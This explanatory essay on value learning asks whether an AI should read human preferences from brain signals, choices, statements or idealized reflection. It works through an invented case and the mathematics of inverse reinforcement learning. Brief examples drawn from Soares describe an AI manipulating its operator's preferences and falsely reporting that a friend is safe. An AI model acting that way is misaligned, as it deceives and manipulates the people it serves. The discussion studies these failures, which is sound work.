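# Choosing the Level of Description from Which Human Preferences Are Read

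## What it means to read a preference, and from where

Value learning is the attempt to build an AI system that learns what people want instead of being given a fixed goal. Researchers took it up because good goals are very hard to write down. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a superintelligent machine whose goal is to eliminate cancerous cells from a human body without harming the patient. That goal does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard once suggested a system that would learn to recognise happy faces and voices and then act to bring about more of them. Soares points out that the best way for it to score well would be to manufacture huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that mimic happiness, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. Patching a goal like this does not help much, because a system banned from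 making animatronics would take the next best route, perhaps drugging people.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed "value learners", agents that learn and maximise a utility function (a score for how good each outcome is) that they do not know at the start. Designers must give such an agent an idea of what counts as evidence about that function. Soares similarly argues that a capable system might build a detailed model of the world and mark off one part of it as the model of its operator, but someone would still have to define explicit rules for extracting the operator's preferences from that part. The model could accurately represent every neuron and still contain nothing labelled "preference". Designers have to decide where to look for preferences, and they would often find different preferences in different places.

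Everyday systems raise the same problem. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues observe in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) that efforts to align AI, including language models, rely heavily on giving users what their choices or clicks suggest they want. But clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect anything they value.

### Preferences, policies and reward functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, adds that this evaluation is total, meaning that it takes in everything about the options that matters to the person. Someone who likes the taste of wine better than that of water may still prefer the water if they have to drive home.

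Economists and decision theorists often use a simpler notion of preference. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes it as a function that takes in the state of the person and of the world and outputs a decision, with everything in between treated as a black box. This is convenient for modelling behaviour, because the modeller doesn't need to know anyone's reasons, but it can be badly wrong as an account of what people value. Sotala cites a test for young children called "Less Is More", in which a child points at one of two trays and receives the treats from the other. The black-box definition implies that many three-year-olds prefer fewer treats, because they frequently point at the tray with five and so get two, even though they understand the rule.

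Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. A policy is a rule for what a person or machine does in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to states or actions, and in a model of a person those numbers represent what the person wants. Normally the designers supply the reward function and the machine learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine instead observes behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) notes that IRL assumes a person who acts approximately optimally, which is a serious limitation when the person is still learning how to get what they want.

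An AI that copies a person's policy also copies the mistakes in it. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* argues that imitation can at best match what humans do, whereas an AI with a function that captures what they care about could do better for them than they could have done themselves.

Psychologists also use the word "reward", to mean the feedback from which a brain learns. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that IRL instead recovers the total value that an outcome has for a person, and so their preferences, but not what produced them. For example, if a person cares about money only for what it buys, IRL would give money a high value and leave out the reason.

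### Four levels, and an invented case

A level of description is a way of describing a person, and four levels include something an AI could treat as a preference. At the neural level, the person is a brain, and the AI could use a value signal, which is activity that rises and falls with how much an option is worth to them. At the behavioural level, the person is a chooser, and the AI infers a revealed preference from their choices. At the verbal level, the person is a speaker who reports a stated preference in words or on a rating scale. At the idealized-reflective level, the person is a judge with better information and time to think, and the idealized preference is what they would want, or would want for themselves, under those conditions.

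Ana is an invented person whose preference looks different at different levels of description. Every evening she eats either crisps or fruit, and she picks crisps on 8 evenings out of 10. A brain scan shows a stronger value signal for crisps. When asked, she says she prefers fruit. If she thought about it for a week with good information, she would choose fruit on weekdays and crisps at weekends. An AI that stocks her kitchen must order food for the next seven evenings.

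| Level the AI serves | What it takes Ana to want | Order for the week |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | Crisps over fruit | 7 crisps |
| Behavioural | Crisps on most evenings, fruit on a few | About 6 crisps, 1 fruit |
| Verbal | Fruit over crisps | 7 fruit |
| Idealized-reflective | Fruit on weekdays, crisps at weekends | 5 fruit, 2 crisps |

No two orders match, even though all four facts about Ana are true. A better scanner or a longer record of her evenings would therefore not resolve the conflict.

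The behavioural order also depends on how the AI models Ana's choices. It copies her policy, with crisps and fruit in the proportions she chose them. An AI that instead fitted one unchanging reward function to the same ten evenings would assign crisps the higher reward, treat the two fruit evenings as noise and order seven portions of crisps. That order would agree with the scan, even though the AI used no scan data. If Ana turned out to choose fruit only after a run, a reward function that depended on exercise would fit better, and the order would change again.

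What the AI buys also changes the behaviour it sees next. If the cupboard holds only fruit, Ana will eat fruit on ten evenings out of ten, and her behaviour will seem to confirm that the order was right. Soares describes a dangerous form of this loop, in which a system gives a high rating to actions that manipulate its operator into having preferences that are easier to fulfil. Forbidding the system to influence the operator would not solve the problem, since even a question has some influence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sees the loop already at work in social media. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that algorithms that select content to maximise clicks learn to make people's clicks more predictable.

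### Evidence and target

"Which level should the AI use?" combines two questions. One is about the evidence the AI observes, and the other is about its target, the preference it is there to serve. Russell's three principles for a new kind of AI separate them. Under the first, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, so those preferences are the target. Under the second, the machine is uncertain at first what they are. The third makes human behaviour the ultimate source of evidence about them. A reader can accept all three principles without believing that a preference is only a pattern of behaviour.

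Suppose the AI in Ana's kitchen aims at what she would want after her week of thought. It cannot observe that, because the week has not happened, so it has to infer it from what she eats, what she says when asked, and whether she complains on Wednesday about Tuesday's crisps. If the AI served her choices instead, eight evenings of crisps would be enough to establish what she prefers. Since it serves her considered judgement, they are only evidence, partly of her taste and partly, perhaps, of what is easiest to reach for when she is tired.

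The idealized level can therefore easily be the target but hardly ever the evidence. The neural level may work better as evidence than as a target. Someone who thinks it absurd to serve a brain signal for its own sake can still learn something from a scan about what Ana enjoys.

People already treat choices as clues to what someone prefers. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) showed 50 people several episodes in which an agent went to eat, and asked them whether the agent preferred a vegetarian café or a doughnut shop. The café got 54 per cent, plus or minus 7 points, while the paper's model, which allowed for human error, put the probability at 59 per cent. The split is so close to even that this experiment alone is weak evidence. Across its experiments, though, the paper found little support for the simple rule that an agent values most whatever it chooses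 most.

A case from Soares shows how far the evidence for a preference can differ from its target. An operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. Either way, it reports that the friend is safe. The second course may look better to the operator, who sees only the report and the improvements. Most operators would be horrified if they knew the facts, because their preference concerns the friend and their own contentment is only evidence about it.

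Combining several kinds of evidence does not settle which preferences to serve either. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work that estimates people's preferences among values from observed decisions, texts and conversations with stakeholders. Collecting all three kinds of evidence about Ana could still leave open whether a system should serve the preferences shown by what she eats or the ones she states.

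### What an AI could aim at

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives the best-known list of possible targets. The list has six entries and mostly covers one person with one AI agent.

1. Instructions: the agent does what the person tells it to do. King Midas shows the danger, since he got exactly what he asked for.
2. Expressed intentions: the agent does what the person means. That takes a grasp of language and culture, and the person may still mean to do something foolish or harmful.
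3. Revealed preferences: the agent does what the person's behaviour shows they prefer. The data are easy to get, but people choose things that harm them, and people who have had little may have learned to want little. Choices also give scant guidance for situations that rarely arise, such as emergencies.
4. Informed preferences: the agent does what the person would want if they were rational and informed. To find that out, someone must put a corrective filter over the preferences they observe, and a rational, well-informed person can still want something terrible.
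5. Interest or well-being: the agent does what is objectively best for the person. But something can be in a person's interest, as stealing might be, without their being entitled to do it.
6. Values: the agent does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Then someone must decide which values, and who gets to choose them.

Gabriel favours the last, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. Gabriel and colleagues later also considered the developer and society, because an assistant can serve its user while harming other people. Ana's snacks affect almost nobody else, so her case lets us examine the level of description separately from whose preferences count.

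In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin (2021) starts from human psychology and distinguishes four ways people treat things as valuable. The first is choosing something, or being disposed to choose it. The second is holding an evaluative attitude, such as a desire, an intention, a belief that something is good or a judgement that it is better than something else. The third is having what Butlin calls subpersonal evaluative representations, the values for actions and outcomes that reinforcement learning theory attributes to the brain. People need not be aware of these. The fourth is having dispositions to treat stimuli as valuable in cognition. These include the disposition to take pleasure in something and the reward function in the psychologist's sense, an innate tendency to treat things like food or injury as good or bad for learning.

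The two lists line up with the four levels only roughly.

| Level | Gabriel's targets | Butlin's ways of valuing |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | None | Subpersonal values; dispositions to take pleasure; reward functions |
| Behavioural | Revealed preferences | Choices and dispositions to choose |
| Verbal | Instructions; expressed intentions | Evaluative attitudes, so far as people report them |
| Idealized-reflective | Informed preferences; values, if people endorse them on reflection | None |
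| Outside all four | Interest or well-being | None |

Gabriel's list has no neural target, as Butlin's does. Butlin catalogues only how people actually value things, so his list omits Gabriel's entry for how they would value them after thinking harder. The two lists match least closely in the verbal row. A desire or an intention is a state of mind, and the sentence that reports it is evidence that may be incomplete or insincere. When Ana says that she prefers fruit, an AI could take her words as an order, or as a sign of an attitude that she might hold more or less firmly than she lets on.

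Well-being is not one of the levels because it does not depend on what Ana prefers, however her preferences are described. A dietitian who had never met her could fill in much of the order. Butlin uses well-being differently, to test whether a set of someone's values makes a good target. It does only if a life that scored highly by those values would be good for that person. Butlin's assessment of the brain's reward function by this test is mixed.

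A test of that kind uses a standard from outside the data, and Gabriel argues that such a standard is unavoidable. What people do or already believe does not establish what an AI ought to do, because people can be mistaken. Anyone who trains a system on human behaviour has already decided whose behaviour to include and what to treat it as evidence of. Ana's AI might make that decision by pooling the four levels as evidence of a single preference, or by asking Ana how she wants the AI to read her, but watching her eat for ten more evenings would not settle it.

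## Whether preferences are brain states, patterns in behaviour or ways of describing people

Ana's brain scan, the record of her snacks over ten evenings and her own words supported different conclusions about what she wants to eat. How much that matters depends on what a preference is. If it is a state of her brain, then her snacks and her words are symptoms of it, and a good enough scan could in principle show which of them is misleading. If it is a pattern in what she does, the scan matters only so far as it helps predict what she will do next. If talk of preferences is a way of describing people, two good descriptions of Ana might differ without there being anything further to discover.

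### Marr's levels and Dennett's stances

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in his 1982 book on vision that to understand an information-processing system, we have to describe it at three levels. One of his examples was a cash register. The computational level describes what the machine does and why. The machine adds, because addition fits the rules of shopping: buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order in which goods are rung up should not affect the bill. The algorithmic level describes how the machine represents numbers and the steps it takes to add them. The machine might add decimal digits from right to left and carry the tens, or it might use binary. The level of physical implementation describes the gears or transistors that run the algorithm. Each level constrains the others only loosely, since many algorithms can add and many kinds of hardware can run any one of them.

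In this scheme a reward function belongs at the level of computation, because it states what Ana's choices are for, and a value signal belongs nearer the hardware. A wrong total on a till is a fault because everyone knows that a till is supposed to add. But nobody has written down what Ana is supposed to do, so an observer can't look up whether her two evenings of fruit are part of the computation or faults in it.

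In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett approached this question through the ways an observer can predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, the observer uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, the observer ignores the make-up and assumes that the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but this method fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium.

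An observer taking the intentional stance ignores the design as well and treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of its beliefs. For people, the observer starts with wants for survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain, procreation and entertainment, then adds whatever the person believes to be good for them or a means to their other ends.

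Speech lets us attribute much more specific desires to people. Nobody could say that a diner wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy unless the diner asked for it. Dennett thinks that language also distorts desires, because people often have to state them more precisely than they hold them. A customer who orders baked beans, for example, has no particular number of beans in mind. He adds that once people have declared a desire, they acquire an interest in getting exactly what they said.

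According to Dennett, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted by attributing them to it. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because this gives us no prediction that we did not already have. A thermostat is a harder case. Its control mechanism could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal state concerns temperature only because somebody has connected it to a boiler. As a system gains more senses and more ways of acting, fewer interpretations fit it. Dennett says that for a rich enough system a single interpretation becomes compulsory in practice, though never in principle.

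### When a pattern is real

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) proposes that a pattern exists in some data if there is a more efficient description of the data than a full list, whether or not anyone can think of it. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots, printed as ten rows of alternating black and white blocks, with random errors in some of the dots. Transmitting the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but describing the blocks and then listing the exceptions takes fewer.

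The saving shrinks as the number of errors grows. By the standard formula from information theory, listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong and about 730 if a quarter are. If half are wrong, it takes the full 900, and the picture no longer contains the pattern, even though the same program printed it.

The test also applies to Ana. Suppose she eats crisps on 80 per cent of the evenings in a year. A full list of her choices takes 365 bits, and "crisps, with these exceptions" takes about 264. If the exceptions are the evenings when she went for a run, and the observer already has a record of her runs, then "fruit after a run, otherwise crisps" takes hardly any. Both shorter descriptions pick out a real pattern. The second predicts her choices better, but someone has to keep track of her runs.

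Dennett makes the same point with two gamblers. Jones bets on a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise and allows for fewer. If Brown insists that his pattern is the real one, Jones can answer that he is getting just as rich with less work. How much accuracy to give up for simplicity depends on how dangerous errors are and how much calculation the gambler can do.

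Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway, to consider whether someone who understood the lowest level completely could do without talk of wants. Each cell is on or off, and one rule governs the whole grid. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. Nothing is hidden, and an observer can use the rule to predict every future state perfectly. A large enough arrangement of cells can also act as a general-purpose computer, and so can play chess. One estimate is that this would take around ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across. An observer who applied the rule would have to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to find the next move, while one who guessed that the arrangement was playing chess could just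 work out which move was best for white.

### Whether desires depend on the observer

Dennett's view seems to imply that desires exist only for observers who need them to predict behaviour. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection with the example of Martians who know enough physics to predict Wall Street particle by particle. They would have no use for the intentional stance, so humans would seem to them to have no beliefs or desires.

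Dennett replies that an observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. The Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something real if they did not see that countless other movements could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict what will happen after they overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, telling her husband to pick up some wine on his way home with the boss. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after tracing every near-collision on the road, and would find the human's success baffling.

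Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks the word "stance" causes much of the trouble, because it makes Dennett sound less of a realist than he is. Bennett would allow us to explain behaviour by wants only when doing so unites episodes that have nothing else in common, rather than leaving the choice of stance free. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it meets a certain chemical, that one stimulus explains the behaviour and we don't need to mention wants. But if an animal responds to many kinds of situation with many kinds of movement, and the situations share only the fact that it can do something to get food, we can explain its behaviour by saying that it wants food.

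An observer can apply Bennett's condition in Ana's kitchen. If Ana just takes whichever packet is at the front of the cupboard, its position explains what she eats in the evenings without any preference for crisps. But if she also walks to a second shop when the first has sold out, and borrows a bag from a neighbour when both are shut, only the goal of getting crisps explains all these actions together.

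Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects less to the role of the observer than to the theory's starting assumption of perfect rationality and its treatment of desires as useful fictions. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, people naturally assume that he is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. In another example, Smith buys and eats a chocolate bar even though he knows it will give him a week of painful hives. Stich holds that if we credit people only with the desires they ought to have, as the theory requires, we cannot even say that Smith wanted the chocolate.

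Dennett has at times allowed a rational framework to be corrected with empirical knowledge of human failings. Value learning needs the same correction, since a machine that assumed the boy was perfectly rational might conclude that he valued two cents above honesty. Stich would drop the ideal of rationality altogether. In his account, people attribute beliefs by comparing others with themselves, so they have no difficulty when someone makes a familiar mistake but struggle when the mistake is bizarre. Attribution therefore depends on who is doing it, perhaps more than in Dennett's theory. Stich still insists that beliefs are internal states that cause behaviour, so brain science could in principle show that people have none.

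In 1981 Dennett thought it possible, but of almost no practical importance, that radically different interpretations of a person could be equally good. *Real Patterns* describes a case where the difference matters. Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently, and over the long run each predicts her behaviour about equally well. Brown's interpretation implies that she will kill herself, and Jones's implies that she will not. Even if she does, Jones can treat his error as noise, just as Brown does when he is wrong about whether she will order steak or lobster. Dennett concludes that no deeper fact need settle which of them has described her real beliefs and desires. A gambler can accept that, because wins on some bets make up for losses on others, but someone who has to decide whether to help Ella cannot average over cases in that way.

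### The same dispute in economics

Economists have been arguing about the nature of preferences since Paul Samuelson laid the foundations of revealed preference theory in 1938. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism Versus Behaviourism in Economics*, define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs are only constructs that redescribe what people do, and mentalism as the view that they are real phenomena that, like electrons, nobody can observe directly.

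The best-known behaviourist manifesto is Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005). They argued that evidence about the brain cannot refute an economic model, because the model contains no claims about the brain. On their view, an economist who writes that a shopper maximises utility is claiming only that the shopper's choices are consistent in a certain way. A critic at Econlib (2006) accepted the logic, since a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but thought that they came close to making economics separate from brain science by definition. *How mindless is standard economics really?* disputes their description of the field, arguing that standard economic theory has content that no choice procedure could reveal and that economists already use other evidence to fill the gap.

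Daniel Hausman argues against behaviourism that a choice reveals a preference only if the observer knows what the chooser believed the options were. If Ana takes crisps because she believes the fruit bowl is empty, her choice shows that she prefers crisps to nothing. It doesn't show whether she prefers crisps to fruit, even if there was a pear in the bowl.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts the point about belief but denies that it defeats the theory. Thoma argues that the economist has to mention mental states to describe the options Ana takes herself to have, but can still treat her preference as a pattern in her choices among them. Another objection is that a pattern explains nothing, since it is circular to say that Ana chose crisps because she tends to choose crisps. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers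 that an explanation can work by bringing many separate choices under one description, without naming a cause. This is close to what Bennett asks of an explanation by wants.

Dietrich and List are mentalists, but they reject the view that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that their position may not be stable. If a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between what a person perceives and what the person does, then hypotheses about mental states become hypotheses about inputs and outputs, and mentalism becomes harder to distinguish from behaviourism.

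In 2019, the philosopher of economics Francesco Guala took a position between the brain-state and behavioural views. He argued that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different underlying causes. Fragility is similar in that a wine glass and an eggshell both break easily, but for different physical reasons. On this account, Ana prefers crisps to another snack if she tends to take the crisps when she believes both are available, whether the cause is taste, habit or something else.

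That seems the best fit for what economists do, and it explains why they can leave the question of causes open. A crisp manufacturer forecasting sales has little reason to care why Ana buys crisps. The AI that stocks her kitchen has more reason, because if the cupboards were rearranged, a taste for crisps would probably persist, but a habit of reaching for the nearest packet might not. The economists' dispute is mainly about how to explain and predict choices, and a theory adequate for that may still leave out what someone needs to know to serve Ana well.

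### Three kinds of access to an agent

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, restates the problem in terms of what an observer can access. With black-box access, the observer can put the agent in any situation and watch what it does, but cannot see inside it. Complete black-box access reveals the agent's whole policy. With white-box access, the observer can follow the algorithm step by step and see which module passes information to which. With structured white-box access, the observer also has labels for the modules, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

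Black-box access is like having a program that one can run but not read. White-box access is like having the source code with every name replaced by random letters, and structured white-box access is like having it with the names intact. People have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box access to one another. They see what others do, and they have a built-in theory of mind that supplies labels for mental states, so they take a speaker who freezes on stage to be afraid.

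Complete access to a system at one level of description gives complete knowledge at that level, but inferring the next level is difficult. For example, many algorithms can produce the same behaviour. One can always add steps that don't affect the behaviour, and physicists once had two very different formulations of quantum mechanics that proved to be equivalent. Engineers who infer a system's workings from its behaviour usually choose the model that suits their purpose. Armstrong thinks that favouring simpler algorithms also works well here.

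Getting from the algorithm to the labels is harder. Suppose an observer could read Ana's algorithm and saw that it stores two numbers for each snack, multiplies them and picks the snack with the higher product.

| Snack | First number | Second number | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisps | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Fruit | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

Ana chooses crisps over fruit using an algorithm that combines two numbers for each snack. One observer labels the first number "belief that the snack is fresh" and the second "how much she likes it". On this reading, she prefers fruit but avoids it because it is often past its best. Another observer swaps the labels, and on that reading she prefers crisps. The algorithm's steps and Ana's choices are the same under both readings, but an AI that could guarantee fresh food would bring her fruit on the first reading and crisps on the second.

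Armstrong describes worse cases. An observer can apply the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" only to wires that pass information along, and label everything else "action selector". Ana then acts but wants nothing in particular. Choosing the simplest labelling does not rule this one out, because it is simpler than a sensible labelling, which must specify where one module stops and the next begins. Armstrong had already helped to prove that simplicity does not pick out the right reward function. Millhouse (2021) proposes a more realist version of Dennett's test, under which a system has a pattern if a short program can interpret it as having that pattern. It is not obvious that this test would exclude Armstrong's bad labellings, because the programs for them are also short.

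Adding more content to the idea of a preference does exclude them. For example, an observer might assume that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Then, if one of Ana's two numbers for fruit jumps whenever she squeezes a pear, that number is probably the belief. Armstrong also lists the assumptions that a certain behaviour shows a bias, that sudden changes in what people want tend to accompany personal crises, and that a red face and shouting mean anger. In his earlier work he called assumptions about an agent's values or biases normative assumptions. People have to supply them because observation alone reveals at most the unlabelled algorithm. Armstrong hopes that a few will be enough, but he allows that beliefs, preferences and biases may be so tangled in the brain that even many examples would not separate them.

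Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, notes that the goal of gathering purple berries acts as an instruction to the parts of a system that control movement. It is also a hypothesis about where to find nutrition, relative to the further goal of getting enough to eat. A single state can therefore be desire-like and belief-like at once. Petersen thinks that inspecting a machine's state will not usually be enough to establish what it values.

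One critic of Armstrong's scheme questioned a more basic assumption, that some part of the algorithm is the preference and merely lacks a label. The preference might instead be a function of the algorithm's parameters, f(a, b, c, d), that only onlookers ever calculate. The centre of population of the United States, Dennett's example of an abstract object, is similar. The positions of all the inhabitants determine it, but no inhabitant need live there or know where it is. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but added that some interpretations may still be clearer or more useful than others.

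If the critic is right, searching Ana's brain for where her preference is stored could fail even with a perfect scanner. The scan would supply a, b, c and d, but somebody would still have to choose f. A more hopeful reply is that an AI would choose the same f as people do, because goals make behaviour much easier to describe. When two hockey teams change ends, an observer who knows what each team is trying to do only has to switch which end each is attacking, while one who has only catalogued the players' movements must start again. Armstrong answered that people find this division simple because they have a human theory of mind, and that experiments would have to settle whether a different kind of agent would find it simple.

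### Why the best predictor may leave out wants

Charlie Steiner, who also writes about value learning, gives a reason to doubt the hopeful reply. He asks how an AI could see people the way people see each other, which he calls an artificial intentional stance. Suppose a programmer trains an AI to model the world as accurately as it can, then adds a rule that it should treat one object, the user, as an agent with desires. The user wants to eat a strawberry.

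Steiner thinks the rule fails because "eat" and "strawberry" belong to the same human-scale description as "want". People think of a strawberry as something to pick, buy or eat. If the AI's best model of the strawberry is a mass of biochemistry, the added rule lets it represent the user's desires but not the things the user desires. The AI would need to model the whole world in terms of what it offers the user, and then connect that model to its own plans. Otherwise it could understand what the user wanted and still act on something else.

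A similar difficulty affects cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a scheme in which a person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows at the start. The scheme assumes that an agent of a specified form produces the behaviour the AI observes, but strictly speaking, the whole universe produces it. An AI that can model only part of the universe might draw the boundary of "the agent" somewhere other than around the person.

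More training in prediction would not supply the right stance, because the AI already has a model that predicts as well as it can, and the stance is meant to be a different model. A designer could follow Dennett and reward the AI for predicting well with little computation. Steiner is sceptical of that too. People may talk of wants because it is efficient, but people's psychological models have changed over history, so more than one model could be efficient. Dennett's example of the gamblers also supports this doubt, because the best balance between simplicity and error depends on how much calculation one can do, and a powerful AI could do far more than a human.

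Dennett uses his Martian example to argue that beings who communicate and make predictions must regard themselves as having beliefs and desires, so a capable AI would probably have these concepts. But he admits that such beings might fail to apply them to humans. Steiner concludes that the AI will have to learn the intentional stance from people, using information about how they understand one another. He later proposed letting people's views on how they should be modelled guide the choice of model. The model would need enough detail to capture what matters to a person, but not so much that it stopped describing them in terms of beliefs and desires. An AI might predict what Ana does every evening from her blood sugar and the position of the packets in the cupboard, without needing to represent what she wants.

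## Inferring preferences from choices

An AI in Ana's kitchen needs a rule for inferring what she wants from what she does. Economists wrote the first such rules for shoppers, and computer scientists have since written others for drivers, robots and the people who rate chatbots' answers. All these rules assume that people mostly choose what they prefer. At best, they allow for random mistakes, and systematic errors are harder to account for.

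### Consistent choices

Samuelson's revealed preference theory began with shopping. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost less, the purchase reveals that they prefer the first. Samuelson required that the shopper not also reveal the opposite preference. Suppose crisps cost £1 a portion one week and fruit £2, and Ana spends £10 on two portions of crisps and four of fruit. The next week the prices swap, and she spends £10 on four portions of crisps and two of fruit. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for £8. If she always prefers more food to less, no single set of preferences explains both purchases.

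A shopper could meet this condition and still prefer basket A to B, B to C and C to A. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the work that followed from a theorem Afriat published in 1967. By this theorem, a utility function that rises whenever the shopper gets more of everything can explain any finite list of prices and purchases if, and only if, the list contains no cycle of this kind in which the shopper passed over a strictly cheaper basket at least once.

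It is easy to show that no utility function fits purchases that form a circle, because going round the circle would require a basket to have more utility than itself. If there are no circles, a computer can solve a set of linear inequalities to find two numbers for each purchase, a utility level and a positive weight that converts money into utility. Each purchase then gives an estimate of the utility of any other basket. The estimate is the purchase's utility level plus its weight times the other basket's cost minus the purchased basket's cost, both at that week's prices. Taking the lowest estimate for each basket gives a utility function that fits every purchase.

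The theorem needs the assumption that more is better. Without it, a constant utility function would fit any list, since someone indifferent between all baskets might buy any of them. The theorem also guarantees only that some utility function fits, and usually many do.

If crisps and fruit cost the same, Ana's choices over the ten evenings pass Afriat's test because choosing each at least once is consistent with indifference. They would also pass if she had chosen crisps five times or once. To learn something from the eight-to-two split, an observer needs a model in which people choose some things more often than others.

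### A decision process with the reward missing

Many choices also have consequences later on. Computer scientists represent these with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a discount rate. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much. The value of an action combines its immediate reward with what it leads to:

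Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount rate, and uses a record of what someone did to infer the reward function R.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) works out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go through the derivation. A policy is optimal if, in every state, it picks an action with the highest Q. If the reward depends only on the state, it is the same whatever the person does there, so it drops out of the comparison. The chosen action must then lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. Every alternative action in every state adds one such inequality.

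A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any observed behaviour, just as a constant utility function fits every shopping list. To rule out such answers, Ng and Russell chose the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. They also added a penalty that favours rewards of zero in all but a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Both rules are reasonable ways to pick one answer, but neither is based on evidence about the person.

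Ana's two evenings of fruit are harder to explain. Someone who always took the best option would have eaten crisps on all ten evenings, unless they were indifferent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount that the computer scientist Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected to margin methods in 2010 because real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and because the modeller's list of features always leaves out something the person cared about.

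### Noisy choices

Researchers now usually assume that people choose better options more often without always choosing the best one. In the standard model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value), so that

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / (the sum of exp(βQ(b)) over every available action b)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0 they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the best. With two options, the formula reduces to

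ln(P(crisps) / P(fruit)) = β × (Q(crisps) − Q(fruit))

Ana chose crisps four times as often as fruit, and ln 4 is about 1.39. If tonight's snack has no effect on later evenings, its value is just its reward. So if β is 1, crisps are worth 1.39 more to her than fruit, and if β is 2, they are worth 0.69 more.

Ten evenings provide little evidence. A standard 95 per cent interval for how often Ana would choose crisps in the long run goes from about 49 to 94 per cent, which corresponds to a difference in reward (with β at 1) of between just below zero and about 2.8. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, is one way to handle this uncertainty. It assigns a probability to each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as choices come in. An AI that began with even odds between "Ana is indifferent" and "crisps are worth 1.39 more" would give the second a probability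 of about 87 per cent after the ten evenings.

The formula doesn't specify why the choices vary. According to Rawat and Rust, economists who use it assume that people always choose what is best for them at the time, and that the choices look random because the observer can't see everything that affects them, such as a passing mood. Bayesian IRL treats the variation as error. Ziebart and colleagues argued that an observer should assume as little as possible beyond the data, and so should choose the most random policy that matches the person's average behaviour. All three approaches lead to the same equation for a single evening's snack. But if Ana wanted fruit on two evenings, as the economists would assume, the AI should keep some in the house, whereas if those choices were mistakes, it should order only crisps.

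The method works well for some practical purposes. For example, an algorithm can learn what drivers care about by guessing how much weight they give to distance, traffic and other factors. It works out which routes noisy drivers with those weights would take, then adjusts the weights until the simulated routes match the real ones on average. In 2008 Ziebart's group used this approach on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the paths it had held back for testing. Barnes and colleagues later fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of IRL.

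### What choices cannot distinguish

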